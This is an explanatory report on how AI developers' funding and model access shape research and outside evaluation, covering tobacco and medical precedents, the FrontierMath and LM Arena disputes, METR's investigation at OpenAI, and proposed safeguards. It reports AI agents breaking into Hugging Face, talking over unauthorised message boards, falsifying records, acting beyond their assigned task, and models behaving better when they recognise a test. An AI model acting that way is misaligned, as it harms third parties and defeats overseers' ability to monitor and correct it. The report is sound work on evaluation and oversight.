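Interviews can show some of what happens before a researcher starts work, much of which surveys of papers leave out. Gururaja and colleagues interviewed language processing researchers in 2023, and Aitken and colleagues quote one who explained why academics use existing software to compete on major benchmarks: "You have to start [with] the infrastructure that is there." The researcher describes a practical limit that required no instruction from a company.

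Grants work differently because an applicant has to guess what the funder wants. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that professors adjust their proposals to suit company reviewers, who may think of fairness as a mathematical problem rather than a political one. This could happen even if the reviewers choose the proposals they honestly think are best. It is a plausible explanation for the many papers that offer mathematical definitions of fairness, though computer scientists might prefer mathematics whoever funded them.

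Company projects may also change a researcher's outlook. *Big Tech Companies' Impact on Research* (Hassanpour, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes the idea that an academic who takes on one company project after another gradually adopts an "industrial viewpoint". It also says that researchers on company projects often feel powerless when the company and the university disagree. Six students wrote the report for an ethics course. Although its title refers to one faculty of information technology and electrical engineering, its argument relies on earlier publications. The report is useful as a description of what young researchers worry about, but not as evidence of how often it happens.

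Access to models can have a similar effect to a grant. In July 2026 OpenAI began offering 100,000 researchers free use of ChatGPT's advanced features, starting with 10,000 at a limited number of universities, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). The programme is part of a $250 million initiative to support science. Researchers with small budgets will find OpenAI's system cheaper to use than a competitor's, so more papers may use it even if OpenAI attaches no conditions. Gnewuch and Ruas's method would miss this kind of support unless researchers mentioned it in their acknowledgements.

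The hope of a company job is the hardest influence to measure. Anthropic has hired more than a third of its past safety fellows, so a new fellow has reason to choose work that its staff will admire. This could improve her research, because those staff know the field well, but it could also discourage her from asking whether the company should release its models. To test whether job hopes change what fellows study, researchers could ask new fellows which questions they most want to study, then compare the later work of those who applied for company jobs with that of similar fellows who did not.

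### OpenAI and the mathematicians

A dispute in mathematics in the autumn of 2026 is an example of a company influencing a field without paying most of the people in it. On 8 September OpenAI released its model's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The company also reported that the model had produced many other significant results, which it had not yet published.

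Mathematicians disagreed about whether this helped them. Twenty-five leading mathematicians wrote in an open letter that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*. They feared that companies racing to announce solutions would leave no time to explain new ideas or credit earlier work.

OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), and invited others to join. AGMAI has nine members and is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026), a member, writes that members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements. These protections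 are useful, but OpenAI still decided what the group could see of its unpublished results.

The group soon showed it was willing to disagree with the company. It asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI then asked developers to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers cannot use. A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from such a model.

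The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, responded that "mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. The association also accused OpenAI of consulting AGMAI while ignoring its main request.

The argument then turned to who should interpret the results. On 25 October AGMAI warned that companies designating mathematicians to do this could restrict the community's freedom to decide for itself and favour people whose interests matched the company's. *Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science* (Seskir, 2026) describes this warning and OpenAI's announcement the next day. OpenAI said that its outside working groups would reach their own conclusions and had helped to decide how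 it released the results. It was also funding the Simons Foundation to support work on AI-generated mathematics under independent management. But OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of the first organisers influenced who took part first and who had early access.

OpenAI withheld one of the results it announced that day, a 1,147-page proof its model had produced about Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind modern physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a committee of five physicists will decide what to do with the proof and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. Caution is reasonable, since a wrong proof of that length could waste years of other people's time, but for now only five people can work on a major claim.

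Sam Raskin, a mathematician at Yale, says he keeps hearing that leaders of mathematical institutions receive undisclosed payments from Anthropic or OpenAI. This is hearsay, and *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA*, the French news report on mathematicians pledging not to use AI that quotes him, gives no names or amounts.

The dispute shows how a company can influence a research agenda by choosing the problems, the timing and the first readers. Mathematicians who spend the next few years interpreting 722 manuscripts will probably have less time for their own questions, but the release is too recent for anyone to have measured how many changed topics.

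This difficulty is more serious in AI safety research. When a developer picks a few outsiders to examine an unreleased model, it also decides who can warn of problems and which faults they have time to look for. Outsiders without access to the model cannot check a claim about its safety the way any patient mathematician can check a proof that OpenAI has published.

### What tobacco and medicine show

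The strongest evidence that companies can steer research topics comes from the tobacco industry. Beginning in 1954, American cigarette companies paid for independent research on smoking and health through a body later called the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986, it had provided more than $130 million for research that had produced nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

Much of this research was sound, but most of it had nothing to do with tobacco's effects on health. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that lawyers often chose the projects, and that they refused proposals that accepted that nicotine was addictive or smoking dangerous. The council preferred research on the basic biology of cancer, or on other possible causes of lung disease, such as keeping birds as pets. As in the invented example, the industry could change the literature without scientists falsifying anything, by choosing which honest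 researchers could do more work.

The public learned the reasons for these choices because lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release internal documents. Nobody has comparable documents about AI grants. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that the comparison is also imperfect because most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and because it is much harder to trace an injury to an algorithm than a death to cigarettes.

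Medical researchers have measured the link between sponsorship and results more systematically. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. For instance, if 50 of every 100 other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

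Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard checks of their methods, and were better at concealing from patients and doctors who was receiving which treatment, so poor methods did not explain the difference. However, their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. A sponsor can also influence a result by choosing a weak treatment for comparison or by leaving an unfavourable trial unpublished. Selection probably also explains some of the difference, because a company has little reason to pay for an expensive trial of a drug it expects to fail.

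Lundh and colleagues studied conclusions rather than topics. A 2018 review by Fabbri and colleagues, *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, is closer to the question about AI. It covered 36 studies, mostly in health, 19 of which compared research topics across sponsors. Companies tended to favour work on products and activities they could sell. This supports the suspicion about AI, but most of these comparisons were also made at a single point in time and have the same selection problem.

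Two parts of the medical comparison apply well to AI. Like a drug company, an AI developer has a product whose sales may depend on the findings, and it often controls the material researchers need. A developer that helps design a test can also choose a favourable comparison.

The comparison is weaker on measurement. Hundreds of drug trials test whether a treatment works better than an alternative, so reviewers can sort the results into favourable and unfavourable. AI safety papers address many different questions, and readers may disagree about which answers help a developer. A finding that a model could assist with a cyberattack is bad publicity, but it also shows investors that the model is powerful. Medicine also has public trial registers, where reviewers can look for studies that a company started but never published. AI research has no equivalent that covers most of the field. The 34%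 figure therefore shows that concern about sponsors is reasonable, but it cannot be used as an estimate for AI.

### Replies to the criticism

Defenders of company funding point out that developers pay for research that embarrasses them. Anthropic's models misbehaved in its fellows' blackmail study, and OpenAI's study with Apollo cast doubt on whether OpenAI's training had worked. Aitken and colleagues cite Gulbrandsen and Smeby, who found that academics with company funding published more and that the money helped them study more novel and interesting subjects.

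These examples show that company-funded researchers can publish bad news, but not that all bad news is equally likely to be published. Blackmail by AI models is a fault that several developers share, and it supports the case for more of the research that Anthropic's safety teams already do. A study showing that one company's paying customers had become dependent on its chatbot would be harder to present as a success. The best test would compare the proposals a company rejected with the ones it funded, but outsiders rarely see the rejected ones.

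Public and philanthropic funders also steer research. They supported 51% of the papers in Gnewuch and Ruas's data, while companies supported 10%, so their preferences probably affect more researchers. For example, Chinese state laboratories set topics for doctoral students, and MATS gets nearly all its cash gifts from two philanthropies. A professor who gives up a company grant may just end up following another funder's priorities.

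Funders would still influence research without company money, but developers' money raises a particular concern because a charity or research council usually has no product that the findings could damage. Some other funders do have similar conflicts of interest, such as a ministry that promotes its national AI industry or a donor who has invested in a developer. A field is safest when it has several funders with different interests, so that if one dislikes a question, another can still fund it. Company grants can add to that variety as long as they don't replace other sources.

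Academics have their own incentives, some of which favor criticism. Accusing a famous company of wrongdoing may attract more publicity than finding no problem, and a professor who warns about corporate power may be hoping for public money to counter it. Mathematicians who object to AI-generated proofs sincerely believe in their ideas about understanding, but they are also defending their profession. Abdalla and Abdalla say they chose the tobacco comparison partly to "leverage the negative gut reaction" to cigarette companies. The comparison may make readers more alert to conflicts of interest, but it also encourages them to assume what the study could not prove.

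Critics can also have funders with commercial interests. Google dismissed research by the Campaign for Accountability, one of its critics, because the money came from Oracle, a Google competitor. Abdalla and Abdalla observe that Google was accepting the same argument critics make about its own grants. A fair study of AI safety would therefore record what every funder stood to gain from the answer, whether that funder was a developer, charity, government or competitor.

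## Can evaluators who depend on developers judge their models?

Evaluators who depend on a developer can find serious faults in its models and publish them, as METR did with OpenAI's in August 2026. But the developer usually decides which models they see, for how long, and which confidential details they may publish. An outside report that describes faults is therefore more informative than one that describes none.

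### How an outside evaluation works

Private evaluators have no general legal right to see an unreleased model, so they normally need an invitation from the developer to evaluate one. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments use only public information and products. When developers share more, they usually negotiate a separate contract each time, and the public rarely sees the terms. The developer can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators, which would gain work if audits became routine, but the terms METR has published support the paper's description.

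Formal terms are fairly new. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access.

The developer first decides which version of the model to share. Until recently this was often the final checkpoint, the copy saved at the end of training, which evaluators received shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late or too little:

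- A model may already have caused harm inside the company, where staff often use it long before the public can.
- The fault may lie in the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone cannot reveal.
- The model may recognise that it is in a test and behave better, as OpenAI's models did in the scheming study.

Apollo has an interest in this argument because it has been preparing to work inside developers.

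Evaluators often have little time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some people testing OpenAI's newest models had only days, compared with six months for GPT-4. METR received OpenAI's o3 three weeks before its release that month. Three weeks is enough to run a standard set of tasks but leaves little time to investigate a strange result.

METR has published the terms of two engagements from 2026. In the first, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot. In the second, METR investigated one incident at OpenAI, which this section covers later.

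| Term | Pilot with four developers | OpenAI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One-month assessment window | Six days at OpenAI |
| Models | Each developer's most capable internal models | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model involved |
| Other information | Models' full reasoning and non-public facts about their use and monitoring | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, their messages, and talks with staff |
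| Power over the draft | Developers could remove their own non-public information but could not veto the report | OpenAI could remove non-public information, except the basic terms of the work |
| Withdrawal | Any developer could leave silently before approving the use of its information | OpenAI decided whether to invite METR back |

The pilot gave METR more editorial freedom than earlier agreements, some of which required a developer's approval before METR could publish. METR sent the four companies a courtesy draft a week before publication and made only minor changes in response. It concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation but could not make it hard to shut down.

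The pilot is a weaker check because developers had the right to leave without the public knowing. If five developers had joined and one had left after seeing poor results, METR would have published a report on the other four, and readers would not have known that a fifth had taken part. There is no evidence that this happened, but the pilot's terms would have hidden it.

METR also admits that its need for good relations with developers affected its decisions. It challenged only the more important redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful researcher might drop such claims about anyone, so the admission doesn't prove bias, but readers can't check which claims METR dropped.

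### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Developers can also influence evaluation by funding the tests. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, and the best models of the time solved fewer than 2%. Epoch kept most of the problems secret, since a model trained on the answers could score well without being good at mathematics.

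OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but its contract prevented Epoch from saying so until about the time OpenAI announced its o3 model. The facts came out in stages:

| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch published FrontierMath without naming OpenAI as a funder |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%, and Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support |
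| January 2025 | A contractor for Epoch complained online that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's role, and Epoch confirmed that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions |
| April 2025 | Epoch tested the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10% |

Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said that six mathematicians who had contributed told her they had not known OpenAI would have privileged access. Most were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

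Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, accepted the criticism and said Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 to check OpenAI's results. But Epoch was still preparing this held-out set when the dispute began, so nobody outside OpenAI had yet verified the December score.

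The lower score Epoch found in April has ordinary explanations, though it looks suspicious. OpenAI had tested an earlier version of o3 in December, probably with more compute, and Epoch used a newer set of problems. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower figure, close to the one Epoch later found.

A held-out set is a better test of whether a model has learned the answers. OpenAI also paid for Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch released in July 2025, but Epoch withheld from OpenAI the solutions to 20 of the set's 48 private problems. When Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro in early 2026, the model solved 10 of those 20 problems but only 5 of the 28 whose solutions OpenAI had. A model that had memorised those solutions would have done better on the 28. This is good evidence that OpenAI kept its promise for that model, but it doesn't settle what happened with o3.

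Even without training on the problems, OpenAI's researchers could still use them to find a model's weaknesses or choose between two versions, which rivals without the solutions could not do as easily. The secrecy also did harm even if nobody cheated, because mathematicians worked for months without knowing whom they were helping, and early readers did not know that a developer had paid for the test.

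### Meta and LM Arena

LM Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, ranks chatbots by public vote. A user asks a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. LM Arena converts the votes into a rating for each model. Developers cannot memorise the questions in advance, but they can tune a model to please voters.

Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025 and advertised that one of them, Maverick, ranked second on LM Arena with a rating of 1,417. In smaller print, Meta disclosed that it had tested an "experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download. Researchers soon noticed that the experimental version wrote longer answers and used many more emojis.

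Within days, LM Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and that Meta had not interpreted the rules as LM Arena expected. It published more than 2,000 of the contests so that others could examine the answers, changed its rules, and added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it came 32nd.

Meta said it routinely experimented with customised versions, and its head of generative AI denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. After leaving Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, LeCun told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

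A second complaint was that developers could privately test several versions of a model on LM Arena and publish only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published at the end of April 2025, Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tried 27 private versions there before the Llama 4 release.

Choosing the highest-rated version inflates its score even if every version is equally good. If the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 ratings will be, on average, about 20 points above the true value. New votes on the released model will gradually correct the error, but the developer can announce the inflated rating on launch day.

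LM Arena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit several versions, and that the paper contained factual errors. Several of the paper's authors had a motive to complain because they worked for Cohere, a developer that competed with Meta on the same ranking. But others could check the number of private versions, and LM Arena's defence was mainly that its policy allowed them.

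LM Arena has since become a company with a commercial interest in good relations with developers. It raised $100 million from investors in May 2025 and later that year began selling evaluations to businesses, including some of the developers whose models it ranks. However, thousands of voters still produce the ratings.

A safety evaluation can go wrong in the same ways as FrontierMath and LM Arena, although neither is a safety test. A developer could pay for the test and see the questions, submit a version that customers never receive, or report the best of many attempts. Outsiders detected the Llama 4 problem quickly because they could compare the version Meta released with the one it advertised. They can't make that comparison when a developer keeps the model private.

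### Who pays the evaluators

The main evaluators get their money from charities, governments, investors and developers:

| Evaluator | Main source of money | Tie to developers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Free use of models |
| Apollo Research | Charitable grants at first; it now also sells monitoring software | Agreements to assess developers' models |
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | Voluntary access to models, and developers' money for a research fund |
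| Irregular | Investors and customers | Sells security testing to developers |
| Accenture, for its work at Anthropic | Anthropic | A joint business group |

METR has the clearest published policy on funding. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. Its named supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR also says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses any that remain in its assessments of companies.

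METR's rules on donations have become stricter. METR used to consider gifts from developers' employees, as its founder explained in a post (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*). It excluded senior decision-makers and required such gifts to make up less than half of its funding. It now refuses all donations from employees of leading developers and gifts made at their direction. This protects METR from a conflict of interest that would otherwise grow as those employees' shares rise in value.

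An unsigned newsletter article, *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, argues that much of the money for safety groups comes from people with ties to Anthropic. METR's list of supporters includes one such source, the Survival and Flourishing Fund of Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor. But METR names more than a dozen other sources, and neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures is among them. The list doesn't give amounts, so readers can't use it to calculate the fund's share. The link to Anthropic is indirect, and there is no evidence that it has softened METR's findings about the company.

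The same article makes the stronger point that METR avoided depending on developers for money but still depended on them for access. METR used about $400,000 worth of access in the six-day OpenAI investigation, and few charities could afford to spend that much on a single incident.

Commercial evaluators have a more direct conflict of interest. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have cited its work when releasing models. It raised $80 million in 2025 from investors who want it to grow, and it has only a few large developers to sell to, so losing one could hurt its business. But Irregular also needs a reputation for finding real weaknesses, because a flattering test doesn't help a developer that wants to secure its model.

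Apollo's position is changing as it builds a business. It sells a monitoring product called Watcher, and if a developer whose models Apollo evaluates bought it, that developer would become Apollo's customer.

Government institutes don't need developers' fees, but governments have other reasons to keep developers happy. The British department that runs the AI Security Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 about using AI in public services and encouraging investment. The institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also rely on developers to share unreleased models voluntarily.

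People move between evaluators and developers in both directions. Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR, while Mikita Balesni of Apollo and Tomek Korbak of the UK institute went to OpenAI. Evaluation staff who hope for a job at a developer face the same pressure as students on joint programmes. But former developer employees often know where to look for problems. Under civil service rules, the British government can impose conditions or a waiting period when civil servants, including the institute's staff, take a new job. Private evaluators have no common rule of this kind.

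### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account. The case is an unusually good test of whether evaluators who depend on a developer can judge its models, because METR published the terms of the investigation, its doubts and its findings together.

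Two METR employees and one from Redwood first spent two days at OpenAI. They could read only about 285 agent records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the limits of this material in its private drafts, and OpenAI invited the team back twice, for two days each time. By the last visit, the team had about 1,300 records, including the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. The team also spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

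METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, such as how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they did. The seventh, which OpenAI added, was whether the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. The question was fair because the test's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of its targets could not be attacked in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks had looked for ways to cheat. The question also directed some attention away from OpenAI's models and towards the test.

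The agreement excluded several questions that matter more for safety:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs were adequate

OpenAI also limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July. METR knew from OpenAI's public presentation that agents had compromised some of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but it could not examine those events.

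The agreed scope also limited what METR could check. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that METR was not allowed to use. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using the model. METR could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data. It estimated that its records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board.

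Nobody could read all this material in six days, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that also ran the other 5% or so of the agents in the incident. METR found that the model often accepted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing and once failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. METR did not notice the model lying but could not rule this out.

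OpenAI took part in editing the report and could remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the internal model was trained. METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments. It says it worried throughout that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, but it stands by its conclusions.

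METR still published findings that OpenAI would not have welcomed. It reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated with each other, and that about 700 joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task. At least 7% of the records contained entries that agents had falsified, though as far as METR could tell, these were all small experiments. METR also reported that OpenAI paused some tests in early July after agents misused an internal system, then approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day, agents were again using that system to send each other unauthorised messages.

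This is a weaker test of METR's freedom because some of the bad news was already public. OpenAI had disclosed the agents' message board at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face had published its own account, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret by silencing METR. A better test would be a serious fault that only the evaluator and the developer knew about.

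Some LessWrong commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* rejected the word "independent". One argued that OpenAI's power to redact the report and refuse future access gave it broad editorial control. Another thought the team was far too small and its questions too narrow. Others replied that OpenAI had twice given the team more data, and that a limited outside report was much better than only the company's version.

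Under the definition of research independence used here, the critics are largely right. METR did not freely choose its questions, did not get all the access it needed, and could not publish everything without OpenAI's consent. The investigation was still valuable because METR checked OpenAI's account of the agents' behaviour against the original records, corrected its own early mistakes and told readers which questions it had not been allowed to answer. The report is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

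### The pledges to embed evaluators

The incident strengthened the case for placing evaluators inside developers before something goes wrong. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month several developers signed a voluntary agreement at the White House that included working with independent auditors or evaluators.

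More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of 18 September 2026. They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose their methods, findings and access. The letter says a developer should not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or pay it according to what it finds, but does not rule out all payment by developers. It also asks developers to use several evaluators and let them disagree in public.

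Anthropic's first choice, the consulting company Accenture, did not meet these conditions. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Each also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture has the staff to examine a large company, and with annual revenue of about $70 billion, it does not need Anthropic's fees to survive. But a damaging report could hurt a business from which Accenture hopes to profit.

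The letter's signatories have interests too. A rule barring evaluators from other business with developers would exclude many large consultancies and leave more of the work to specialist non-profits. That doesn't make the rule wrong, since an evaluator with something to sell to a developer has an obvious reason to judge the developer's models leniently.

Anthropic's second step came closer to the letter's terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or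 operationally. METR meets the financial conditions, but the operational one is harder to meet because an embedded evaluator cannot do its job unless the developer continues to give it access.

OpenAI moved more slowly, and a staff dispute complicated the process. It dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Balesni and Korbak, believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the employees shared. But Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If so, evaluators could lose some of the candid conversations that employee-like access is supposed to provide.

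On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, praised the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He thought they might satisfy the weaker White House agreement, which OpenAI mentioned when it announced them. He hoped this first phase would lead to fuller access.

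By late November 2026, Anthropic had begun to provide the kind of access it had promised, and OpenAI had signed contracts for narrower access. Both arrangements were too new to show how the companies would react to a damaging finding.

### Deeper access and greater dependence

An embedded evaluator can see problems that an outside evaluator would miss. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the company's models had been making unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator with access to training records and staff might have noticed this and asked what OpenAI was doing about it. A team that received only the finished model would have had to provoke the behaviour in its own tests.

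But an evaluator with more access has more to lose. A developer can end the arrangement, and the evaluator's staff may come to like the people whose work they are judging. A reader of METR's pilot report wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator." This may be less true now that developers have made public promises, because expelling METR would embarrass Anthropic. A developer can still apply pressure quietly by answering questions slowly or calling more information confidential.

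A simple calculation with invented numbers makes the trade-off clearer. The chance that the public learns of a serious fault is the chance that an evaluator finds it, multiplied by the chance that the evaluator publishes what it has found:

| Evaluator | Finds the fault | Publishes if found | Public learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the company | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Embedded | 70% | 60% | 42% |

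In this example, embedding is better for the public even though it makes the evaluator much more reluctant to publish. That would no longer be true if the chance of publication fell below about 39%, since 70% of 39% is roughly 27%. Nobody knows the real figures. The embedded evaluator might also protect users by persuading the company to fix a fault that neither ever reveals. But its presence could reassure the public about a company that had ignored its advice.

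Deeper access also creates a security risk. Evaluators hold secrets that criminals and rival companies might want, and they have fewer resources than developers to protect them. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. The damage was limited, but METR treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

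Keeping these secrets also makes it harder for evaluators to discuss their work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that staff use code names for developers and keep a log of accidental disclosures. These precautions make developers more willing to share information, but they also leave an embedded team with a growing number of facts it cannot tell even other evaluators, who might otherwise spot a mistake.

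For this reason, embedded evaluators cannot replace those who work without a developer's permission. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend sustained investment in testing by people outside the developers, with new tests and questions that developers have not seen. Outside researchers can publish a result that the developer dislikes with little risk to their next project. If their results conflict with an embedded team's, both groups can investigate the discrepancy, provided the developer lets the embedded team discuss it.

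## Which safeguards protect independence, and what do they cost?

Most safeguards address only one or two channels of influence. If outsiders award a developer's grants, for example, the developer can't pick the winners, but it can still refuse them access to its models.

| Safeguard | Channel it addresses | Who bears most of the cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of funding | Money | Authors and journals | Common journal rule, weakly enforced |
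| Pooled funds with outside selection | Money and choice of topic | Funders, who give up control | Voluntary, with a long record in air-pollution research |
| Public compute | Access | Taxpayers | In use, but small |
| Legal protection for testers | Access | Developers, which must tell testers from attackers | Mostly voluntary |
| Right to platform data | Access | Platforms and regulators | Binding in the EU, with early problems |
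| Limits on delay and secrecy | Contracts | Developers | Voluntary, with a precedent in medicine |
| Right to change topic or supervisor | Choice of topic | Training programmes | Exists in a few programmes, with no published results |
| Independent audits | Access and contracts | Developers | Mostly voluntary, with some new laws |

### Disclosure and shared funding

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt, but researchers often neglect it. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) counted more than 1,000 recipients of Meta grants or fellowships named on the company's research blog. In the publications database OpenAlex, they found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta or Facebook as a funder.

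One of these figures counts people and the other counts papers, so they don't give a rate of disclosure. A grantee might have written five papers or none, and the database may miss some acknowledgements. Better evidence comes from papers whose authors named a company as a funder and still declared no competing interests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues blame habit more than deceit. They want journals to ask authors, reviewers and editors directly about company ties, and to retract papers whose authors hide them.

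Full disclosure lets readers see who paid, but it doesn't change which questions the company chose to fund. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (Heiss and Freiling, 2026) therefore proposes independent agencies that would collect money from companies, invite proposals and choose the projects. Some of the developers' pooled safety funds already work partly this way.

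The Health Effects Institute in Boston has used a similar arrangement since 1980. In 1977, the US Clean Air Act began to require vehicle makers to test how their emissions affected health. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other, and the result was "dueling, defensive science", according to the institute's *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions*. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed to set up an institute that both sides could trust.

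The EPA and the worldwide vehicle industry normally provide balanced funding for the Health Effects Institute. The agency's share was $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). If the industry matched that over five years, the institute received about $10 million a year in total from both.

An independent board governs the institute, and separate committees choose and judge the research, so the people who chose a study don't have the final say on its quality. HEI Energy, the institute's programme on oil and gas, uses the same structure. A research committee writes the calls for proposals, selects the studies and oversees them. A review committee then examines the final reports and publishes commentaries on their strengths and weaknesses.

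The Health Effects Institute has published results that its industrial funders had reason to dislike. In 2000 it released a reanalysis of two large American studies that had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. Industry groups had questioned the studies, partly because outsiders could not see the raw data. An independent team obtained the data and largely confirmed the findings. More recently, the institute funded a study that found that national limits on exhaust emissions, which carmakers pay to meet, had probably reduced harm to newborn babies (*Annual Report 2025*).

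These cases are evidence that company money can support unwelcome research when the company doesn't control the grants. They don't show how often the institute avoided a difficult topic, and the institute itself wrote much of the published record.

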